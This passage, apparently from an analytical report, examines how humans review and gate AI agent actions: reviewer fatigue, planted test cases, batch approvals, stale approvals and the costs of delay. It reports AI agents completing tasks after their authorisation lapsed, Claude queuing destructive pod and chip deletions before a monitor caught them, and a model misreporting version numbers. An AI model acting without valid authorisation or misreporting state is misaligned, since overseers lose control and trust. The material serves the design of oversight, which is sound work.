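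Turan's argument depends on the quality of the gate as much as on the stamina of the reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones they see in a queue of 40 but only 50% in a queue of 100. Sending all 100 catches 5 harmful actions. Sending 40 at random catches 3.2 on average, because about 6 of the harmful actions never reach the reviewer. If the gate picks 40 that include 8 of the harmful actions, the reviewer catches 6.4. The shorter queue is safer here only if the gate gets at least 7 of the 10 harmful actions into it.

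The gate's quality matters less in a fail-closed system, because the system also stops the harmful actions left out of the queue, though it stops the harmless ones too.

### Planted test cases

People searching images also miss a target, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% purely because targets became rarer. When targets are rare, people mostly demand more evidence before saying that one is there, but they don't seem to get worse at telling a target from a harmless object.

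Reviewers of agent actions read text instead of searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size. But if it carries over at all, experiments like Hossain and colleagues', where half the requests were unsafe, will overstate how well reviewers would do in a real queue.

One remedy is to plant known targets among the real items. Airports do this by projecting images of imaginary weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 planted Ts among these trials and gave feedback after each one. The students then found more of the real Ts, with hardly any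 extra false alarms. (The others got their extra trials in a single block, which worked about as well.)

Planted cases may improve detection only for harms that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, the students improved more at detecting a letter the more often it had appeared among the planted cases. Reviewers who practice on planted database deletions might get better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

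Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favourable result. They compared having two people check every image with having one person check it and spend the time saved on planted targets. Planting raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred discs to imitate tumours, it raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. People became more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

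Refusing more readily could still be worthwhile for held actions. If approving a fraudulent refund costs the shop $180 and refusing an honest customer costs it $40, the shift saves money as long as the reviewer refuses no more than four extra honest customers for each extra fraud caught.

Alternatives that sound simpler have mostly disappointed. Becker and colleagues list earlier attempts that failed to remove the effect, including filming people as they searched, showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, and making them wait before answering. The failure of enforced waiting is a reason to doubt that a countdown on the approve button will make people read.

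Planted cases also measure the catch rate, which approval statistics cannot do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to plant flaws in their own agents' work, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, and report how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American regulators already require similar tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, tested Anthropic's automated reviewer this way, but they point out that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. They add that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

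The shop could run a small version of this test by planting fake frauds among the refunds its reviewers decide. If a reviewer decides 240 refunds per shift and one in twenty is planted, the reviewer would see 60 planted frauds in a five-day week. If the reviewer caught 48, the true catch rate would probably lie between 68% and 88%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who misses half, but too wide to detect a drop from 80% to 75%. To look for fatigue, the shop could compare the first and second halves of each shift. After four weeks it would have 120 planted cases from each half, enough to detect a drop of about 15 percentage points. However, the shop could only plant kinds of fraud it already knew about, so a good score would be weak evidence that its reviewers could catch a new kind.

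## Can one approval safely cover many actions?

If reviewers can't give every request proper attention, they could make fewer decisions that each cover more actions. A batch approval is one decision that releases several held actions. Batch approvals come in four forms, which differ in what can run without anyone having read it.

| Form | Example at the shop | What can run unread |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a selection | An employee ticks 40 refunds and approves them together | Any refund the employee skimmed past |
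| Checking a sample | An employee reads 20 of 200 refunds and releases the rest | The other 180 |
| Approving a plan | An employee agrees that an agent should merge duplicate customer accounts | Every merge, since the agent hasn't chosen the accounts yet |
| Setting a standing rule | A manager allows all refunds under $50 | Every future refund under $50 |

Approving actions in batches can clear a backlog very quickly. Reading 200 refunds at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the shop lists them in a table, an employee can spend five seconds on each row, plus two minutes on each of the ten that look odd, and finish in about 37 minutes.

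A table can also show patterns that aren't visible in any single request. Twelve refunds for twelve customers might each look legitimate, but if the table were sorted by bank account, the employee would notice that all twelve go to the same account.

It's unclear how much this helps in practice, because nobody seems to have published an experiment from content moderation or fraud work in which reviewers check the same items singly and in groups. The shop could run one by planting the same kinds of fraud among single items and groups, then comparing how much of it employees catch in each.

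### Why people reject so many plans

Another argument for batches is that people think harder about larger questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

Arithmetic could explain some of that gap. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user would object to each step 3% of the time. If the objections are independent, the user will object to at least one step in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without being any more careful.

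Users also judge plans partly by taste. A developer might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different software library, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to ask for a change. The timing helps too, because a plan often appears soon after the user types the request, before they turn to something else.

The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often users would notice a harmful step. Anthropic could measure this by planting dangerous steps in plans, as in its experiment with permission prompts.

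Even a careful reader can only judge what the plan contains. "Merge duplicate customer accounts" sounds sensible, but the agent may later decide that a father and son with the same name and address are one customer. The employee could approve the plan with limits, such as at most 50 merges, only where the email addresses match, and with the old records kept. The gate would then hold any merge outside those limits. (A plan can also go out of date before the agent finishes it.)

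### Reading 20 refunds out of 200

Sampling saves a lot of time but is a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose a batch of 200 refunds contains one fraud and an employee reads 20 at random. Even an employee who recognises every fraud they read has only a 10% chance of seeing this one, so the shop pays it 90% of the time.

With five frauds in the batch, the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

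(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

The employee therefore finds at least one fraud about 41% of the time. If they refuse only the frauds they find, the shop still pays an average of 4.5 of the five. If finding any fraud leads them to read the whole batch, the average falls to 2.9. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, they would have to read 90 refunds. If the batch contained only one fraud, they would have to read 190 to have the same chance of finding it.

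A clean sample isn't very reassuring either. If the batch contained 26 frauds, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Sorting the batch by risk can change these odds a great deal. Suppose a model scores every refund, and the employee reads the 20 with the highest scores. The result depends on how often a fraud gets one of those scores:

| How the employee picks 20 of 200 | Finds a lone fraud | Finds at least one of five |
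|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 41% |
| Highest scores, which include a given fraud 30% of the time | 30% | 83% |
| Highest scores, which include a given fraud 60% of the time | 60% | 99% |
| Highest scores, when the fraudster knows how to keep the score low | 0% | 0% |

The 83% and 99% figures depend on the model scoring each fraud independently. Five frauds by the same person probably resemble one another, so the model may well miss all five or flag all five. In that case, the chance of finding any of them is no better than the chance of finding a single fraud.

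A fraudster who has learned how to keep the score low would be less likely to be caught by the sorted sample than by a random one. The employee could guard against this by reading the 15 highest-scoring refunds and five chosen at random from the other 185. Any particular fraud among those 185 has less than a 3% chance of being chosen, but after 40 batches the employee will have read 200 lower-scoring refunds, and any frauds among them will show what kinds of fraud the model misses.

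### When every action is fine but the total isn't

Suppose the shop's refund budget is $1,500 a day, and an employee gets a batch of ten $180 refunds. The employee could read all ten carefully, correctly conclude that every customer is honest, and still overspend by $300. Someone approving the refunds one at a time could stop after the eighth, when the total reached $1,440, but approving the batch commits all the money at once.

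The gate can easily add up the payments in a batch and compare the total with the budget. It should deduct that total when an employee approves the batch rather than when the payments go out. Otherwise two employees could each approve a $900 batch against the same $1,500 budget.

The total effect of many actions is harder to measure when no money is involved. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of AI chips during training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Stopping one stuck process is routine, so a reviewer who judged the whole operation by one typical command could have approved it.

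The sequence of actions can matter as well. An agent might propose copying the shop's orders to a new database and deleting the old one. Both changes are reasonable, but the shop loses orders if the deletion runs first, or if it runs after the copy has failed halfway. An employee who approved the changes separately could check the copy before allowing the deletion. If one approval covers both, the software needs to run the steps in sequence and stop if one fails.

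### Insurance claims denied in batches

Health insurance provides a well-documented but disputed example of people making decisions in batches. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Cigna uses a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

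According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even a doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

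All the claims in a batch had the same apparent fault, a mismatch between procedure and diagnosis. But whether a test was justified could depend on the patient's history, which was in the file. Cigna denied one claim for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

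ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, no one would review 285,000 of the 300,000 denials, so appeals couldn't show how often the process was wrong. A random sample could have shown this, because sampling is much better at measuring a common fault than at finding a rare one. If 10% of the denials were mistaken, reading 300 patient files would probably have put the error rate between 7% and 14%.

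Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a later statement in which Cigna said that PxDx isn't powered by AI or an algorithm, that similar reviews are standard in the industry, and that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients could still face a bill, although Cigna said most had no extra costs.

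Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that the process satisfied health plans that promised a decision by a medical director, because doctors used the system to make the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that the plan's plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

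At that stage, the court had to assume that the patients' account of PxDx was true, so it made no finding about how the doctors worked. It also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna's evidence showed that three of the six patients never had a claim go through PxDx, and the patients offered nothing to contradict it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied breaking federal benefits law.

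The case is still undecided. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in August 2026 two named patients remained in the case, both sides were still gathering evidence, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. Another class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Cigna's batches were refusals of claims rather than approvals, so they also show that refusing in bulk isn't automatically safe. If an employee cleared the shop's backlog by rejecting every refund with a high fraud score, many of the honest customers who were denied refunds might never complain.

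### Bulk approval of staff access rights

Companies periodically review which employees can use which systems, often because regulators require it. In a large company, hundreds of managers may have to check hundreds of thousands of access rights, usually alongside their main jobs. IDPro, a professional body for people who manage digital identities, lists review fatigue and rubber stamping among the problems with these reviews, and recommends using risk to decide what to review first.

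*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which managers revoked only 1.2% of the access rights they reviewed. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8% of rights in medium-sized and large organisations are unnecessary. Their estimate was for such organisations in general, so the gap is only a rough sign that the managers in this case approved too much.

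Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles releasing a selection. They asked 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security, to review 160 access rights in an imaginary marketing department. Half the rights were unnecessary. Some participants had to choose every answer themselves, while others started with the rights all marked "accept" or all marked "reject" and could change any answer.

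| Starting answer | Average time | Share of the kept rights that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 22.9% |

Participants who started with an answer took up to a quarter less time, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But with 34 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Half the starting answers were also wrong, so participants had far more reason to keep looking than reviewers do when harm is rare.

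Two of the 102 participants either stopped checking or never started. One kept every right, including the 80 unnecessary ones, and the other removed every right, including the 80 that people needed.

Some companies try to prevent rubber-stamping by making bulk approval harder. A commentary in SecurityWeek describes review tools that turn off the "select all" button, and complains that managers still rubber-stamp, only more slowly. Baumer and colleagues interviewed a specialist who had required a written note for each right under review, and a user filled every box with question marks.

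Giving reviewers more context has had mixed results. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) compared a screen designed to provide that context with two commercial systems. That screen was more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another.

Baumer and colleagues recommend dividing reviews into meaningful groups, such as all the rights of someone who has left the company. They didn't test this, but the reasoning is persuasive. A manager who knows that the person has left can revoke every right in the group without considering each one.

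### When a batch can be judged as one thing

The shop's refunds form a similar group if the courier confirms that it dropped a pallet of 40 coffee grinders on Monday. The employee needs to establish this only once to justify refunding every customer whose grinder was on the pallet.

One approval should cover only actions that perform the same operation, in this case refunding the purchase price to the card used for the order. If the agent has added a few replacement orders and a change of address, the employee has several different decisions to make and can easily miss the unusual items among the refunds.

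The targets should also be alike in the respect that matters to the decision. If forty customers say their grinder arrived broken, their orders also have to be on the courier's list for that pallet. Matching complaints don't make the cases alike, just as matching codes didn't make Cigna's patients alike. Software can check the order numbers against the list for the employee.

An approval that covers a batch of actions needs a limit on their total effect, because one mistake affects the whole batch. A batch of 40 refunds at $180 each comes to $7,200. If an employee wrongly approves one in every 100 refunds, or one in every 100 batches, the average loss per refund is the same $1.80. But each batch error costs $7,200, which a small shop may find much harder to absorb than occasional losses of $180.

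Finally, the screen should show the exceptions first, such as an order that wasn't on the pallet, a customer who has already received a replacement, or a request to pay a different account. The employee decides on these one by one, then approves the rest together. If a third of the batch is exceptions, the employee should probably split the batch up and start again.

Plans and standing rules can meet the same conditions only if the approval includes limits, since nobody knows yet which actions will follow. "Refund broken grinders" needs a maximum number and cost, as in "Refund up to 40 grinders from Monday's pallet, at no more than $180 each." The approved operation must also be narrow. Anthropic considers a rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program practically equivalent to allowing every command, which is why auto mode suspends such rules.

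## When does an approval stop being valid?

Limits on what an approval covers don't help if the approval is out of date when the action runs. Suppose an engineer at the shop approves a new version of the checkout page at 4 p.m. on Friday and schedules the release for 6 a.m. on Monday, when few customers are shopping. Three kinds of fault could spoil the approval over the weekend:

| Fault | What happens before Monday | Problem with the release |
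|---|---|---|
| The facts change | A colleague restructures the orders database | The engineer approved a version that works with the old database |
| Someone withdraws permission | The manager bans releases until a sale ends | The software is unchanged, but nobody may release it |
| A different action runs | The approval says "release the latest version", and a colleague adds code on Sunday | Nobody approved Sunday's code |

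The first two faults produce a stale approval, one whose grounds have changed before the action runs. The third can happen without any delay, for example if the approval screen leaves out part of a command. No single simple check catches all three. For example, comparing Monday's database with Friday's would reveal the restructuring but miss the manager's ban, which changes nothing in the database.

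Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's service for building and releasing software, lets approvers set a later time for an approval to take effect, such as a quiet evening. It also fixes the list of approvers when a release's checks begin, so someone removed from the list on Saturday could still approve a release whose checks began on Friday.

A request in a backlog can also go stale before anyone approves it. If a reviewer opens Friday's request on Monday, the facts in it may have changed since, and then the approval is already stale when they give it.

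### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU: a program checks something, then acts on the result after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem in AI agents. Its test set, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, each with at least two steps. In 56 of them, one step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step relied on it staying the same. A badly timed change could cause trouble in those 56 tasks, but the count doesn't measure how often that would happen.

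Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Combining a check and the action that follows it into a single tool shortened the gap between them by 95%, from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

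Those gaps lasted seconds because no person was involved. Waiting for a reviewer can extend the gap to a weekend, and a person's decision can't happen in the same step as an action that runs days later. The system can still run a new automatic check in the same step as the action, to test whether the person's reasons for approving it still hold.

The best figures in hours come from code written by people. In *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) measured how often changes to Uber's mobile apps broke the main copy of the code, which everyone builds on. A change based on a copy between one and ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main copy.

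The risk of conflict also rose with the number of pending changes. With two changes to the same part of the code, the newest had a 5% chance of working alone but failing in combination, and with 16 the chance was 40%. A long backlog therefore lets approvals age, and each action that leaves the queue may also undermine others still in it. Agents' changes could conflict more or less often than those of Uber's engineers, but the same process applies whenever several agents work on the same files or records.

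### Approvals that outlived their grounds

Agent products have already had failures of this kind. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors have since fixed in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For instance, Cursor's installation screen hid part of the command the user was approving, and OpenClaw let an approval for a command in one folder cover the same command in another. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. In one of these, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

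Another of the five happened in a queue. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), OpenClaw didn't check queued actions against its current rules when it delivered them. If a user tightened the rules in the meantime, an action that only the old rules allowed could still go ahead. OpenClaw now checks the rules on delivery. As Santos-Grueiro points out, a small gap remains because the receiving machine runs the action a little after that check.

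These advisories can't show how common the failures are, because they cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. They do suggest that a time limit on approvals wouldn't be enough, because most of the flaws would have let the wrong action run even one second after the user's approval.

Some popular toolkits also leave the problem to the developer. LangChain's approval software matches each approval to a pending action by its position in the list, and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval or checks outside facts before running the action. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the facts behind it while agents built with LangChain were paused for an answer. All 28 resulting changes to records went through without valid authorisation. OpenAI's toolkit does somewhat better because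 it ties each approval to one particular request and a fingerprint of its details. That should catch a substituted action, but it wouldn't detect that the manager had banned releases.

### Whether agents notice for themselves

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice that their approval had lapsed and stop, using five models on 18 tasks, each with two different changes. The instructions allowed the agent to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. Partway through, the approval was gone or one of the conditions had changed. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task without valid authorisation.

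| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.)

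The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, a careful agent could have found out, but four of the models still finished 8 to 13 of those tasks without authorisation. Claude Fable 5 did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

Notices worked very well for three of the models when they arrived in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12.

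Telling agents about changes is therefore worthwhile, but someone can always withdraw an approval just after the agent last checked, so the service that carries out the action has to check the approval itself.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service require one complete and current justification at the moment the action takes effect. The approval must still be in force, and the facts it depended on must still be true. Any earlier steps it relied on must be finished, and the part of the task that the action belongs to must not have been cancelled. The action must also be exactly the one the approval names, so an approval to update support ticket 42 can't authorise an update to ticket 99.

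A system could check all these points and still make a mistake if it checked them separately. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to ticket 42 at version 7. An edit then makes the ticket version 8. A second person gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8, then withdraws that approval.

| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
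| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

The system has to find a single approval that passes every test. If it checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches version 8, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, but neither is valid for changing the ticket as it now stands. If a third person had approved the change at version 8 and not withdrawn that approval, the change could go ahead despite the two invalid ones.

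This mix-up has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so it is probably a less urgent problem than toolkits that check nothing. The timing of the check matters more, because if the service checks the approval and makes the change in separate steps, someone can withdraw the approval in between. The service has to do both in one indivisible operation, which is straightforward when the same database holds the approvals and the tickets.

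When different services hold the approval and the ticket, the approval service can issue a single-use pass for that exact change, and the ticket service uses up the pass as it makes the change. An unused pass stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval, so it should expire quickly. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole procedure typically took about 50 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with waiting for a person.

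*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid. If the supplier is put on a blocklist after the approval, the paper's system, EffectMatch, refuses the update because circumstances have changed since the approval was given. Each approval can also be used only once. If the program crashes after using it, the approval stays used up, so a retry can't pay the invoice twice.

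EffectMatch also deals with a subtler version of the third fault, in which the approved command runs exactly as written but does more than anyone approved. For example, marking the invoice as paid might trigger a database rule that creates a notification. EffectMatch runs the command provisionally, compares the actual changes with the approved ones, and undoes everything if they differ. On 12 business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault and let the fault-free runs through. This works only while the system can still undo the changes. Once a payment request has reached a bank, EffectMatch can only record the discrepancy and stop later steps from relying on the result.

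### Changes that don't matter

A cautious system might refuse an approved action if anything has changed since the approval. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, does roughly this. It gives each new record of the infrastructure a higher serial number, and rejects a saved plan if the number has increased since the plan was saved. In the help forum post *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, kansberry reported that Terraform had rejected a plan even though the contents of the record were the same.

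Needless refusals lengthen a queue because many of the refused actions come back. Suppose 24 refunds arrive each hour, the reviewer can decide 30, and 10% of approvals fail the final check and need a new decision. The reviewer then gets 24 / 0.9, or about 26.7 requests an hour, and by the standard queueing formula the average time from a request's arrival to its decision rises from 10 minutes to 18. If 20% come back, the load reaches the reviewer's full capacity of 30 an hour, and the backlog never settles. Longer waits also leave more time for circumstances to change, which can cause more approvals to fail the check.

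*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three checks that a system could run just before acting. The trials used 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or promoting a data snapshot to the official version. In some trials, a change made the operation unsafe, such as the snapshot failing validation. In others, the change was harmless, such as an update to an audit field.

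| Check before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Trials with a safe, completed result |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

With no check, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change. All three checks prevented every unsafe change that the researchers had written a condition for, so in those cases the stricter checks added refusals but no safety.

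The 74.4% also understates the result, because in the remaining 25.6% of trials the operation had become unsafe and refusing it was correct. The count of safe results includes trials in which another program had already done the job. The 80% depends on the test's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record in question. That share could be much higher or lower in a real company.

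The check on safety conditions has a serious weakness, because it relies on somebody writing a condition for each hazard. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five every time. One was an expired approval. The conditions required the record to be marked "approved", but not that the approval still be in date. Another was deleting a file that a new job had just started using.

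The two stricter checks stopped three of the five hazards, including the expired approval, because those three altered the record itself. They missed the other two because those altered information stored elsewhere, which neither check monitors.

Adding the missing condition wasn't always enough either. When Zheng and colleagues made the system check for new uses of a file before deleting it, the deletion still went wrong whenever a job began using the file at the same moment. The error disappeared once both programs had to take turns accessing the file's record.

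If a check relies on version numbers, the system should record them itself. Some models in the study misreported the number they had been shown. The smaller model Phi-4-mini did so in 44% of its proposals. Occasionally its wrong number matched the record's new version, so the system allowed an unsafe change. Across the three main models, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of trials when the models reported the version numbers, and in none when the system recorded them.

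### How long an approval should last

Some approvals depend on a quantity that drifts, such as the load on a server, and for these it is possible to estimate how long the approval will stay good. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, start from a simple observation. If a quantity is a distance *m* from its limit and can move by at most *b* per step, it can't reach the far side of the limit in fewer than *m*/*b* steps. The largest possible movement is usually unknown, so they replace it with an average of recent movements:

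validity period = distance to the limit / recent average change per step

The average weights the latest change at 10% and the previous average at 90%, and treats rises and falls the same. A cap keeps the period from growing too long when the quantity hardly changes.

Suppose the shop allows a release only while its servers are below 80% of capacity. At 4 p.m. on Friday the load is 70%, up from 65% an hour earlier. Before that hour, it had changed by an average of 2 points an hour. The new average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 points an hour. The load is 10 points below the limit, so the approval should last 10 / 2.3, or about 4.3 hours, which the method rounds down to four. It would expire at 8 p.m., and the release on Monday morning would need a fresh check. If the load were 78%, the approval would last less than an hour.

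The estimate can make an approval last too long or end too soon. An advertisement that brought in many customers could raise the load by 12 points within the first hour. If the load were falling steadily, the formula would still end the approval early, because it doesn't account for which way the load is moving.

Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a self-repairing online marketplace. They looked at whether actions that were acceptable when checked were still acceptable eight steps later. Without a validity period, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approved actions had become unacceptable, depending on the system, compared with 0% to 1.8% with one.

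A method could also get these low rates by refusing nearly everything, so it matters how much refusals hurt performance. Shraga and colleagues measured this only in the sensor network. There, the validity period removed all the expired approvals and left the system's average performance score unchanged at −960, while a fixed deadline for every approval lowered it to −1,200. This is encouraging evidence for adjusting the period to the situation, but it comes from one simulation.

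The eight steps were simulator steps and can't be converted into hours in a human queue. If a system took a step every quarter of a second, eight steps would last two seconds. The approvals also came from a checker that the study defined as always right, whereas a tired reviewer can approve an action that was never acceptable.

An approval's age did not always matter, either. In the marketplace, the share of actions whose status had changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already near 48% after one step and stayed there. When facts change this quickly, even a short validity period offers little reassurance, and a check at the moment of action is more useful. A validity period also can't be used to predict when a manager will ban releases, because a decision isn't a quantity with a measurable distance to a limit.

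### When to recheck, ask again or discard

A failed or doubtful recheck doesn't have to send every action back to a person. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, record the conditions that justify an action when the agent proposes it, then recheck the ones that a later change could affect. Their example is an £80 refund for a defective item, waiting for approval under a limit of £100:

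| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| The record now says the item wasn't defective | Have the agent plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Someone else pays the refund | Block the refund |

The software chose the right response in all 210,000 test runs. But these runs repeated only 15 cases, and Lyu and colleagues had written the rules that defined the right response. The result shows that the software follows its rules, but not whether a shop could write a complete set of them.

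When there is a backlog, the shop should recheck each request at least twice. It should do so first when a reviewer opens the request, so that the reviewer sees current facts and doesn't spend time on a refund that someone has already paid. If 5% of the 240 refunds in a shift were already settled, removing them automatically would save 24 minutes. The shop should check again in the same operation that runs the action, to catch anything that changed after the approval.

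The shop should ask the reviewer again when a fact they relied on has changed but the answer could still be yes. The new screen should show the change first, because a reviewer who remembers the request may otherwise approve it without reading.

Deciding what to do is harder when the record has changed but all the written conditions still hold. Running the action could cause a problem that none of the conditions cover, while asking again takes time. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, a two-minute second review costs $1, so it is worthwhile for a $180 refund if more than about one in 180 such refunds has a problem that the reviewer would catch.

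Clearing a backlog quickly can make approvals stale. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, both approved for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. They might have been compatible, but only checking the conditions could confirm that. Grouping requests by the record they affect would let the reviewer see such pairs together and approve the combined result.

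Actions should leave the queue for good when someone has withdrawn permission or the job is already done. In Santos-Grueiro's study of the five models, 66 of the 108 changes in the protected runs left no permitted way to finish the task, and the agent's only correct move was to stop. A validity period that has run out is different, because the action may still be wanted and a new check might pass. (Expiry rules deal with requests that nobody decided, so a product needs both.)

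An agent that doesn't understand why the system discarded its action may propose it again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small models, in cases where no retry could be safe. When the agents were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried again 48.2% of the time. When they were told which condition had failed and were given the current value, they tried again 1.6% of the time.

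## When does waiting do more harm than acting?

Even a fresh approval can come too late. Suppose an agent that monitors the shop's systems finds the customer database password on a public website and proposes revoking it. Revoking it could lock out staff and break the checkout page, so the gate holds the request. The reviewer has gone home, and because the system fails closed, the password keeps working all night.

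The harm or loss from holding an action depends on how long it is held. It is small for most refunds, so failing closed makes sense, but for the leaked password, doing nothing is more dangerous than acting.

### How delay costs build up

Some harm from delay grows steadily. A runaway computing job that wastes $40 an hour will waste $640 if nobody stops it between 6 p.m. and 10 a.m. The loss from the leaked password would come all at once, but the expected loss grows with each hour of waiting. If there is a 5% chance each hour that a thief uses the password, the chance of a break-in is 34% after eight hours and 56% after sixteen. A software flaw that attackers are already exploiting is similar, except that the hourly risk probably rises as more attackers learn about it.

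Other actions have a deadline. Suppose the shop has until 5 p.m. on Friday to send evidence in a $180 card dispute. Holding the evidence until Thursday costs nothing, but missing the deadline costs the shop $180. To judge this risk, the shop needs to know how often such actions are still awaiting a decision when their deadlines pass, which the average wait doesn't show.

An action can also become urgent because another one has already run. Suppose an agent moves $5,000 between two of the shop's accounts, using one tool to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. If the gate allows the withdrawal but holds the deposit, the money is in neither account, and the wages due that evening may not go out. A gate that checks each action separately can easily cause this. It should request approval for the whole transfer before the withdrawal, and that approval should also cover putting the money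 back if the deposit fails, since the gate might otherwise hold the reversal too.

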